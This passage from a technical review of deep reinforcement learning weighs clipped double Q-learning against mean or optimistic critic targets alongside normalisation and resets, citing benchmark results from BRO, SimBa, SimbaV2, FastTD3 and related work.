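| Technique | DeepMind Control | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Best on the dog tasks and among the top four techniques elsewhere | Very poor |
| Spectral normalisation | Moderately helpful | Helped considerably, especially at a replay ratio of 16 |
| Weight decay | Weak alone | Weak alone, but among the best with resets at a replay ratio of 16 |
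| Resets | Among the most reliable at a replay ratio of 16 | Among the most reliable at a replay ratio of 16 |

Nauman and colleagues therefore recommend layer normalisation for DeepMind Control and spectral normalisation for MetaWorld or a mixed set of tasks. They link this difference to the critic's gradients, which were orders of magnitude larger on MetaWorld at the high replay ratio. The tenfold larger scale of MetaWorld's current rewards may contribute to that gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

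"Regularisation" is therefore too broad a term for what replaced clipping. Replacing clipping with layer normalisation, for example, could leave an agent with a technique that works badly on MetaWorld.

### The dog tasks

The dog tasks show the clearest benefit from regularisation. Nearly all the leading designs for dog trotting and dog running used layer normalisation. At a replay ratio of 2, layer normalisation did very well without a critic method. At a ratio of 16, layer normalisation with resets clearly beat every other pair. Nauman and colleagues then trained the three best designs for four million steps, and their returns came close to those of an agent that plans with a learned model of the environment. They knew of no earlier agent that had learned these tasks as well from joint readings without such a model.

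Every critic method appeared in the leading group. Once an agent had layer normalisation and resets, the choice between clipping, TOP, GPL and no critic method made little difference. Clipping was apparently unnecessary for these agents, but it did not reduce their performance. This result is weaker than the study's general claim that critic methods reduce the performance of regularised agents.

Picking the leaders from 64 designs also exaggerates their scores, for the same reason that Q-learning overestimates. If all the designs were equally good and each average score had a standard error of 20 points, the highest score would be about 47 points too high on average. Layer normalisation appears in nearly all the leading designs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences in score among those designs mean little.

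### Where clipping did harm

In an appendix, Nauman and colleagues compare agents with and without clipping on five tasks. Clipping lowered returns on hopper-hop, and neither layer normalisation nor resets recovered the loss. The same happened on some of the three MetaWorld tasks (pushing, coffee-pushing and hand insertion). Clipping also hurt performance on quadruped running, but there the additional regularisation made up for it.

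The difference between hopper-hop and quadruped running could have several causes. Regularisation may bring the two critics closer together, so that taking their minimum lowers the target less and clipping does almost no harm. Regularisation may instead improve learning in some unrelated way that outweighs the harm from pessimism. The study did not include measurements of the gap between the critics, which would help to separate these explanations.

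These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that clipping is "effective in DMC locomotion tasks" (DMC is the DeepMind Control Suite) but harmful on MetaWorld. Elsewhere, the paper reports that leaving out critic methods helps on both suites. Six of the seven DeepMind Control tasks involve locomotion. Clipping hurt performance on two of them, hopper-hop and quadruped running, and on the two dog tasks the critic method hardly mattered once agents had layer normalisation and resets. Humanoid walking and running are therefore the only clear candidates for a benefit among well-regularised agents.

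The paper's revision history may explain part of the mismatch. The first version by Nauman and colleagues, from March 2024, already contained the sentence about locomotion but not the closer analysis of hopper-hop and quadruped running. The published version added that analysis but kept the sentence.

The two statements could also both be true, but of different agents. Clipping may help an ordinary critic on locomotion tasks and hurt a regularised one, so averages taken mostly over regularised agents would favour leaving it out. That would fit the 2018 ablations of TD3, in which clipping helped unregularised critics on most tasks. Even so, the conclusion does not hold as a general rule for locomotion, and a reader who relied on it alone would get the wrong advice for hopper-hop.

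### Overestimation on a logarithmic scale

In tests by Nauman and colleagues, layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and resets all reduced overestimation more than the critic methods did. This is the study's most direct evidence against clipping as the main remedy, but the study reports the results on a logarithmic scale, which gives runaway values a lot of influence.

The following invented numbers illustrate the problem:

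| Agent | Value bias | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critics, mean target | 1,000,000 | 6 |
| Ordinary critics, minimum target | 100,000 | 5 |
| Normalised critics, mean target | 20 | 1.3 |
| Normalised critics, minimum target | 2 | 0.3 |

Normalisation lowers the bias by a factor of about 50,000 with either target, whereas clipping lowers it by a factor of only 10. Normalisation is therefore the better protection against divergence here. But in critics that are already normalised, clipping still lowers the bias from 20 to 2. If true values cannot exceed 100, a bias of 20 may well be large enough to distort the ranking of actions.

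The real data also included extreme values. Overestimation was highest on the dog tasks, where the critics' gradients exploded even at a replay ratio of 2. The study therefore provides good evidence that general regularisation controls the largest errors better than clipping does. It provides much weaker evidence about whether regularisation also removes the moderate maximisation bias that clipping was designed to correct.

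On MetaWorld, many successful runs had value estimates that were too low, so overestimation was often not the problem. Clipping lowers estimates further, which increases the error when they are already too low. This may be one reason clipping did badly there. However, the plots pool the results of all designs, so some of the low estimates may have come from clipped agents.

### Does lower overestimation explain the higher returns?

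The study also ranked all runs by various measurements and compared each ranking with the one by return. Of these measurements, overestimation was the most strongly related to return on both suites overall. On individual tasks, runs with more overestimation generally had lower returns, except on coffee-pushing.

The analysis does not show that overestimation caused the low returns, because it pools agents with different techniques and replay ratios. Layer normalisation, for example, could lower value estimates and separately improve returns by keeping gradients moderate.

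Part of the relationship between overestimation and performance is built into the measure. Suppose two critics both estimate a value of 60, but one agent's policy is worth 50 and the other's is worth 10. The first critic is 10 too high and the second is 50 too high, only because the second agent's policy is worse.

Overestimation was most severe on the dog tasks, but it predicted returns less well there. The size of the critic's gradients had the most consistent relationship with return on these tasks, and larger gradients went with lower returns. On the other DeepMind Control tasks, larger gradients went with higher returns. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation becomes a good predictor only after an agent has overcome more basic obstacles, such as losing its ability to learn. This is plausible, but one cannot test it with these correlations. If value accuracy were the main reason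 layer normalisation works, one would expect overestimation to predict returns better on the tasks where layer normalisation helped most.

In the 64-agent study, DeepMind Control agents with more inactive units in their critics tended to have lower returns. Bu and colleagues later compared runs that differed only in their random seeds. The share of inactive units after 15,000 steps was no better than chance at predicting which runs would later diverge. Early growth of the value estimates was a much better predictor. In about 78% of pairs on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, the estimates grew faster in the run that later diverged. Bu and colleagues were predicting divergence rather than return, so their result does not contradict the correlation. But it does show that inactive units can accompany poor training without usefully predicting its most serious failure.

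### Agents that learn from images

Nauman and colleagues also tested whether their results carry over to DrQ, a version of SAC that learns from camera images. They added layer normalisation to the critic, full resets every 200,000 environment steps, or both. The table gives final returns from three seeds per task at a replay ratio of 1.

| Task | DrQ | With layer normalisation | With resets | With both |
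|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 173 | 88 | 52 | 89 |
| Cheetah running | 727 | 680 | 716 | 654 |
| Hopper-hop | 75 | 116 | 136 | 167 |
| Humanoid standing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Layer normalisation halved the return on acrobot swing-up and slightly lowered it on cheetah running. On hopper-hop, both techniques appeared to help, and combining them worked best. None of the agents learned to make the humanoid stand, so that task can't be used to compare them. The individual differences are uncertain with only three seeds, but the results don't support a general benefit of layer normalisation when learning from images.

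The low replay ratio may have contributed, since resets mainly help agents that make many updates per step. DrQ may also gain less from another normalisation layer because the version that *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* used already has one, which rescales the image features before they reach the critic. That paper also notes that DrQ learns from the minimum, and none of the four variants changed this. The test therefore doesn't show whether image-based agents with normalised critics need clipping.

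### Partial replications and later work

Other studies have tested parts of the 64-agent design, and their results agree most closely on hopper-hop. On this task, the small-actor agents in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* and the agents that Hussing and colleagues trained with normalised features also did better without the minimum. The three studies used different networks and different alternatives to clipping, so the harm from clipping on this task is unlikely to be due to one implementation.

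The results agree less on regularisation, which barely improved the returns of the small-actor agents. However, those experiments used weaker treatments, such as resetting only the critic's output layer instead of all the networks, and they kept the minimum in the target. If the minimum was limiting these agents, regularising the critic would not have removed the limit. Consistent with this, Nauman and colleagues found that neither layer normalisation nor resets repaired the damage from clipping on hopper-hop.

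In the main follow-up, the BRO experiments, Nauman and colleagues found that dropping clipping had a "much stronger effect" than in the 64-agent study. The earlier study tested only small networks, and the effect of clipping may depend on the critic's size. BRO has a much larger critic, with about five million parameters, and combines layer normalisation, weight decay and resets. The same group ran both studies, so the BRO result is not an independent replication, and the algorithm also differs in several other ways.

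Nauman, the 64-agent study's first author, repeats in the thesis that layer normalisation reduces overestimation more than clipping does, but stresses that the effects depend strongly on the environment. Nauman also argues that underestimation can be more harmful than overestimation because it may never correct itself. Even so, another algorithm in the thesis, Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic, keeps pessimistic targets for its critics and uses a second, optimistic actor to explore.

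## Algorithms that average their critics and algorithms that keep the minimum

The 64-agent study trained small critics. Most of the strongest algorithms since then have larger critics and combine several kinds of regularisation, but they use different targets. Some average the critics, some keep the minimum, and some switch between the two depending on the task suite. Only a few developers have tested that choice with everything else unchanged.

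### A large critic with a mean target

BRO, the 2024 follow-up to the 64-agent study, builds on SAC. Its critic has about five million parameters, roughly seven times as many as a typical SAC network, and applies layer normalisation after every fully connected layer. Nauman and colleagues also use weight decay and reset all the networks at 15,000 and 50,000 steps, then every 250,000 steps. The agent makes ten updates per environment step, or two in BRO (Fast), a version that uses less compute.

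Each of BRO's two critics predicts 100 quantiles of the return. The target averages the two critics quantile by quantile, which corresponds to β = 0. The actor that supplies the next action in the target also learns from this average. A second actor gathers the data and follows an optimistic estimate, which adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to their average.

Nauman and colleagues tested BRO on 40 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MetaWorld and MyoSuite, in which simulated muscles move a hand. After a million steps, BRO's interquartile mean score was 0.945 out of a possible 1. TD-MPC2 scored 0.842 and a tuned version of SAC scored 0.316.

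BRO differs from SAC in too many ways for that gap to count as evidence about the target. In a more direct test, Nauman and colleagues restored clipping and left the rest of BRO unchanged, running ten seeds on each of ten tasks. Restoring clipping was one of the three most damaging changes, along with shrinking the critic to standard size and cutting the replay ratio to 1. Removing the exploring actor lowered performance by about 10% and was not among the three, so restoring clipping presumably lowered it by more.

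The choice of tasks probably enlarged the effect. Four of the ten (hopper-hop, pushing, coffee-pushing and hand insertion) were among the five on which the 64-agent study had examined clipping closely, and clipping had done harm on at least some of them. Restoring clipping also lowered two things at once, the critics' targets and the estimates that the actor tries to maximise.

Clipping hurt BRO more than it hurt the agents in the 64-agent study. BRO's larger critic does not seem to be the reason, since Nauman and colleagues found that BRO's two sources of optimism, the mean target and the exploring actor, helped most with smaller critics and early in training. The timing fits the view that pessimism mainly slows exploration, since an agent has the most left to discover at the start.

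### Did averaging add overestimation?

Nauman and colleagues also report that the mean target improved performance without increasing overestimation. For evidence they refer to measurements on the dog tasks:

| Critic network | Final return | Average Q-value | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's network, with layer normalisation | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Network with spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
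| Ordinary network | 167 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

All three agents used the mean target, so the table compares networks and cannot show what the target contributed. It does show that the mean target is unsafe without suitable normalisation, because the agent with the ordinary network diverged even though it kept the rest of BRO, including the resets.

The critics' average estimate of 58 is below the ceiling of 100 on these tasks, but it could still be too high or too low. The final policies earned about 0.76 per step, which corresponds to true values of about 76 before entropy bonuses. But the 58 is averaged over all of training, including early policies that were worth much less. The critics would have overestimated by 8 if the true average was 50, or underestimated by 7 if it was 65.

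To check the claim, one would have to train BRO with each target and compare both sets of estimates with the returns the policies earned. The table rules out runaway growth under the mean target, but it does not show how much maximisation bias remained or whether the minimum would have reduced it.

### FastTD3 and FastSAC

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (May 2025) found that taking the minimum of the critics' estimates generally did better than averaging them across a range of tasks, using critics without layer normalisation. Their algorithm adapts TD3 to fast simulators by running many copies of the environment in parallel, often 128 to 4,096, and training on batches of 32,768 transitions. They ran each setting three times and concluded that clipping, which means using the minimum, is a setting to tune for each task. Nauman, who led the 64-agent study, is a co-author, and the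 paper presents the two results as compatible, with the mean suited to normalised critics and the minimum to critics without layer normalisation.

FastTD3's critics were categorical, which kept their values within a chosen range, and they used strong weight decay. Taking the minimum helped despite these safeguards, most likely by correcting errors inside that range.

Seo and colleagues also tried layer normalisation with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This slowed training without a significant gain. They suggest that the varied data from parallel environments already kept training stable. FastTD3 makes only a few updates for each round of new data, so errors have fewer chances to feed back into the targets. But it still reuses each transition many times. With 128 environments and two updates per round, each transition enters a batch about 512 times on average,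 twice as often as in SAC with batches of 256 and one update per step.

Seven months later, the same group preferred the mean in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoid robots in simulation with FastTD3 and FastSAC, which applies the same approach to SAC, and then ran the policies on the real robots. Layer normalisation now made training more stable on tasks with many joints, and averaging the critics improved both algorithms. The published comparison of the mean and minimum targets covers FastSAC on one task, in which the G1 follows speed commands over rough terrain.

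The two papers' results are consistent with using the minimum without layer normalisation and the mean with it. But neither paper reports all four combinations of target and normalisation on the same task. The robots, rewards and other settings also differed between the papers, so normalisation may not be the only reason for the reversal.

FastSAC's overall improvement is even harder to attribute. An earlier version had been unstable. Seo and colleagues credit the gains to layer normalisation, the removal of clipping and careful tuning of exploration and optimisation. The new settings included:

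- **Weight decay.** They lowered it from 0.1 to 0.001, because the higher value constrained the networks too much.
- **Exploration.** They limited the standard deviation of the actor's output to 1, where a common implementation allows about 7.4, and started the entropy temperature at 0.001.
- **Action range.** They derived the limits on each action from the robot's joint limits.
- **Adam.** They shortened the optimiser's running average of squared gradients from about 100 updates to about 20.
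- **Discount factor.** They used 0.97 for walking and 0.99 for imitating recorded human movements.

The last two settings could themselves make a mean target safer. When Adam averages over only 20 updates, a sudden jump in the gradients raises its steps to at most 1.1 times the learning rate, instead of the usual 6.6. This weakens one part of the divergence loop, though Seo and colleagues noticed only a slight gain in stability from the change.

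The discount factor matters more for maximisation bias. In the earlier model, an excess of c per target builds up to 99c at a discount factor of 0.99, but only to about 32c at 0.97. The G1 comparison used a walking task, for which Seo and colleagues recommend 0.97, so overestimation may have built up less there than on most benchmarks in this field.

### A normalised critic that keeps the minimum

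*FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm for the same kind of parallel training, combines layer normalisation with the minimum of its critics' estimates on its hardest tasks. It aims to make actors with random outputs competitive on robots with many joints. According to the paper, algorithms such as FastTD3, whose actor outputs a single action, still dominated this setting. Earlier attempts to scale up actors with random outputs included FlashSAC, which relied on faster data collection and training.

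FastDSAC's actor learns to shift its exploration noise towards joints that matter less for the task. Each of its two critics predicts a Gaussian distribution of returns. The target for the mean is SAC's usual one, which uses the lower of the two critics' means.

The update then divides the gap between target and estimate by the predicted variance, so the critic changes more slowly where it predicts widely varying returns. This leaves more time for corrective data to arrive, but it does not lower an inflated target. Xue and colleagues argue that overestimation becomes more dangerous as the number of joints grows, because the actor can move further from the data, and that clipping alone often fails to contain it.

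FastDSAC matched or outperformed FastTD3 on most of the 35 tasks tested. On a HumanoidBench basketball task, it scored about 1,030 against FastTD3's 500. FastDSAC used layer normalisation only on HumanoidBench, where the robot has 61 action dimensions and normalisation was important for stability.

These results show that an agent can combine a normalised critic with the minimum and still perform very well. Whether the mean would have done better is unknown, because Xue and colleagues varied the exploration method, the type of critic, layer normalisation and the target entropy but kept the minimum throughout.

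### Clipping as a setting for each suite

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave SAC a critic with residual connections, layer normalisation and rescaled observations. They tested it on 51 tasks, with clipping for the 14 from HumanoidBench and without it for the 37 from the DeepMind Control Suite and MyoSuite.

The successor, SimbaV2, constrains the critic more tightly. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) rescale the features and most of the weight vectors to length 1. They also rescale the rewards and use a categorical critic with values between −5 and 5. They use clipped double Q-learning only where an episode can end in failure, such as when the robot falls, so they keep it on the 19 tasks from Gym MuJoCo and HumanoidBench and turn it off on the 38 from the DeepMind Control Suite and MyoSuite.

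Neither paper reports a test of this choice. The SimbaV2 design study changes 13 other details, from the loss function to the learning rate schedule. It is also unclear whether turning clipping off leaves the mean of two critics or a single critic, although SimbaV2's basic training equation shows a single critic.

The SimBa paper attributes its improvement over SAC to the network alone, but the target may also have differed. SAC normally uses clipping, and SimBa did not use it on 37 of the 51 tasks. If the SAC baseline used clipping, the comparison changed both the network and the target on those 37 tasks.

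SimBa's results with DDPG are easier to interpret because DDPG has one critic and no pessimism. Replacing DDPG's ordinary networks with SimBa raised the average return on the dog and humanoid tasks by 480 points out of a possible 1,000, over ten seeds. A normalised critic can therefore make good progress on these tasks without taking the minimum of two estimates or averaging them.

However, normalisation does not make every such agent stable. Without its resets, BRO scored below 300 on the same tasks at every replay ratio the SimBa team tried. SimBa needed no resets and kept improving as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16.

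The position of the normalisation layers may explain part of this difference. SimBa normalises the features just before the output layer, so the earlier limit of ‖w‖√d applies to its estimates, leaving aside learned scales and offsets. BRO's last features are the sum of three normalised vectors, one from the first layer and one from each of two residual blocks. The length of this sum can reach 3√d, so the limit is three times as high for the same output weights.

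### When a fall ends the episode

SimbaV2's criterion has a plausible rationale. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it never falls, the value of its current state is 100. If it will fall in ten steps and the fall ends the episode, the value is 9.6. If the episode instead continues after the fall and the robot gets up after 50 steps without reward, the value is about 64.

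A robot about to fall can look much like one that is still balanced, and a smooth critic tends to give similar states similar values, so it can overestimate the value of the state before the fall. The overestimate can be much larger when the fall ends the episode. Ending episodes early also leaves the agent with less data from later in the task.

The earlier results from ordinary critics fit the criterion well. In the 2018 ablations and later tests, pessimism tended to help on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where a fall ends the episode, but not on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early. Clipping also hurt performance on hopper-hop and some MetaWorld tasks, where failure does not end the episode. However, SimbaV2 uses clipping on all the Gym MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah, which should not need it by this criterion.

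In the G1 experiment, which used normalised critics, episodes ended when the robot's torso touched the ground, yet averaging the critics worked better than taking their minimum. The possibility of failure may make the minimum more useful, but it evidently does not make the minimum necessary for every critic.

The SimbaV2 paper also evaluates BRO and SimBa at low replay ratios. The table gives average scores, with each agent's usual target for that suite in brackets. Scores are fractions of the maximum return for the dogs and humanoids, success rates for MyoSuite, and returns relative to the success threshold for HumanoidBench.

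| Tasks | BRO | SimBa | SimbaV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and humanoids | 0.693 (mean) | 0.706 (clipping off) | 0.729 (clipping off) |
| MyoSuite | 0.714 (mean) | 0.743 (clipping off) | 0.847 (clipping off) |
| HumanoidBench | 0.468 (mean) | 0.606 (minimum) | 0.776 (minimum) |

BRO nearly matched SimBa and SimbaV2 on the dog and humanoid tasks, where none of the three used the minimum. It fell well behind on HumanoidBench, where only BRO used the mean. This could mean the minimum helps there, but differences between the networks probably account for much of the gap. SimbaV2 beat SimBa by 0.17 on HumanoidBench although both used the minimum, and BRO reached 0.619 with ten updates per step, without changing its target.

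### A target above the mean

Another 2026 algorithm did well on HumanoidBench with a target more optimistic than the mean. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations*, mix the lower and the higher of two estimates:

y = r + γ [ 0.3 min(Q₁′, Q₂′) + 0.7 max(Q₁′, Q₂′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

For estimates of 50 and 44, the mixture is 48.2, slightly above the mean of 47. The mixture equals μ + 0.4σ, or a pessimism coefficient of −0.4.

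The CIR algorithm constrains the critic's first layer. It applies layer normalisation, rescales the outputs to an average size of 0.1, and passes them through tanh, which keeps every number between −1 and 1. An unusual state or action therefore cannot produce very large inputs to the rest of the network. The later layers also use normalisation.

Lyu and colleagues argue that this constraint already makes the critic conservative, and that taking the minimum would therefore add too much pessimism. Their argument is incomplete, because limiting the first layer's signals can prevent extreme estimates but doesn't force ordinary estimates to be too low. The later layers can still scale the values up or down. Measuring value bias under both targets would test the explanation better than comparing returns.

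Replacing the optimistic mixture with the minimum significantly lowered performance on 14 DeepMind Control tasks, seven of medium difficulty and the seven dog and humanoid tasks. The ablation did not include the mean, so the mixture's benefit may have come entirely from removing the pessimism rather than from going above the mean. Lyu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the mixture converges to the optimal values for any positive weight on the minimum, but the proof does not establish which weight works best in a neural network.

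CIR outperformed SimBa on the 14 HumanoidBench tasks without hands, where SimBa used the minimum. It also did better on six other tasks from that suite, four of them with dexterous hands, but some of those differences were small compared with the variation between runs. CIR did worse than both SimBa and BRO on the dog and humanoid tasks. The networks differ too much for these comparisons to establish which target is better, but the HumanoidBench results show that an agent can do well on that suite without the minimum.

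### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. The case for pessimism is stronger here because the agent gathers no new experience that could reveal an inflated value, so it may keep preferring an overrated action for the rest of training.

Suppose the data cover one action, worth 50, and both critics estimate its value correctly. Nine other actions, each worth 40, never appear in the data, and the critics' errors for them are independent and Gaussian. The table gives the probability that at least one of the nine gets a higher estimate than the known action.

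| Combined estimate | Errors with standard deviation 10 | Errors with standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of two critics | 52% | 2% |
| Minimum of two critics | 21% | 0.5% |

With the larger errors, taking the minimum prevents more than half of the wrong choices. With a minimum over ten independent critics, the probability of a wrong choice would be practically zero. But if the two critics made identical errors, that probability would be 79% under either target.

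The second column shows what normalisation would achieve if it halved the errors. The mean would then be safer than the minimum was with the larger errors, although the minimum would still be safer than the mean. Offline, strong pessimism leads the agent to reject an untried action that is really worth 60, but the data may give it no way to distinguish that action from an overrated one.

An offline agent can be pessimistic without taking a minimum. Some methods subtract a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble, and others keep the actor close to the recorded actions. Lee and colleagues took the second approach when they tested SimbaV2 offline, adopting a rule from TD3+BC, a 2021 method by Fujimoto and Gu. For each recorded state s and action a, the actor maximises

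Q(s, π(s)) − 0.1 |Q̄| (π(s) − a)²

where Q̄ is the critic's average value over the data. Multiplying by Q̄ keeps the penalty in proportion to the values. If every estimate doubles, the penalty doubles too, so inflated values alone cannot make it negligible.

They used three datasets for each of three Gym MuJoCo robots, with ten runs per dataset. Averaging the published scores by robot, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, gives:

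| Robot | TD3+BC | SimbaV2 with the same kind of penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.1 | 65.2 |
| Hopper | 69.7 | 101.4 |
| Walker2d | 91.9 | 93.7 |

Hopper accounts for almost nine tenths of the total improvement. A better network can help when the data are fixed, but this test does not show that it can replace pessimism, because SimbaV2 kept its penalty on unfamiliar actions and its usual settings for these robots include the minimum of its critics.

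The BRO network also improved two methods that learn from fixed data, in tests on maze navigation and tasks for a simulated hand. One was implicit Q-learning, which avoids querying the critic about actions outside the data. The other was behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. Behavioural cloning has no critic and therefore no values to overestimate, so at least part of the network's benefit must come from something other than reducing overestimation.

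The best evidence that normalisation reduces the need for pessimism comes from experiments on divergence. Layer normalisation prevented divergence in Yue and colleagues' experiments on fixed data, and CrossNorm's shared mean prevented it in a separate test. An offline agent whose network uses either method may no longer need a pessimistic target to keep its values finite.

An agent with a regularised network can still choose badly, because its estimate for an untried action can be too high even within the network's limit. RLPD did better on some tasks without the minimum, but this is little evidence about that risk because RLPD also gathered new experience.
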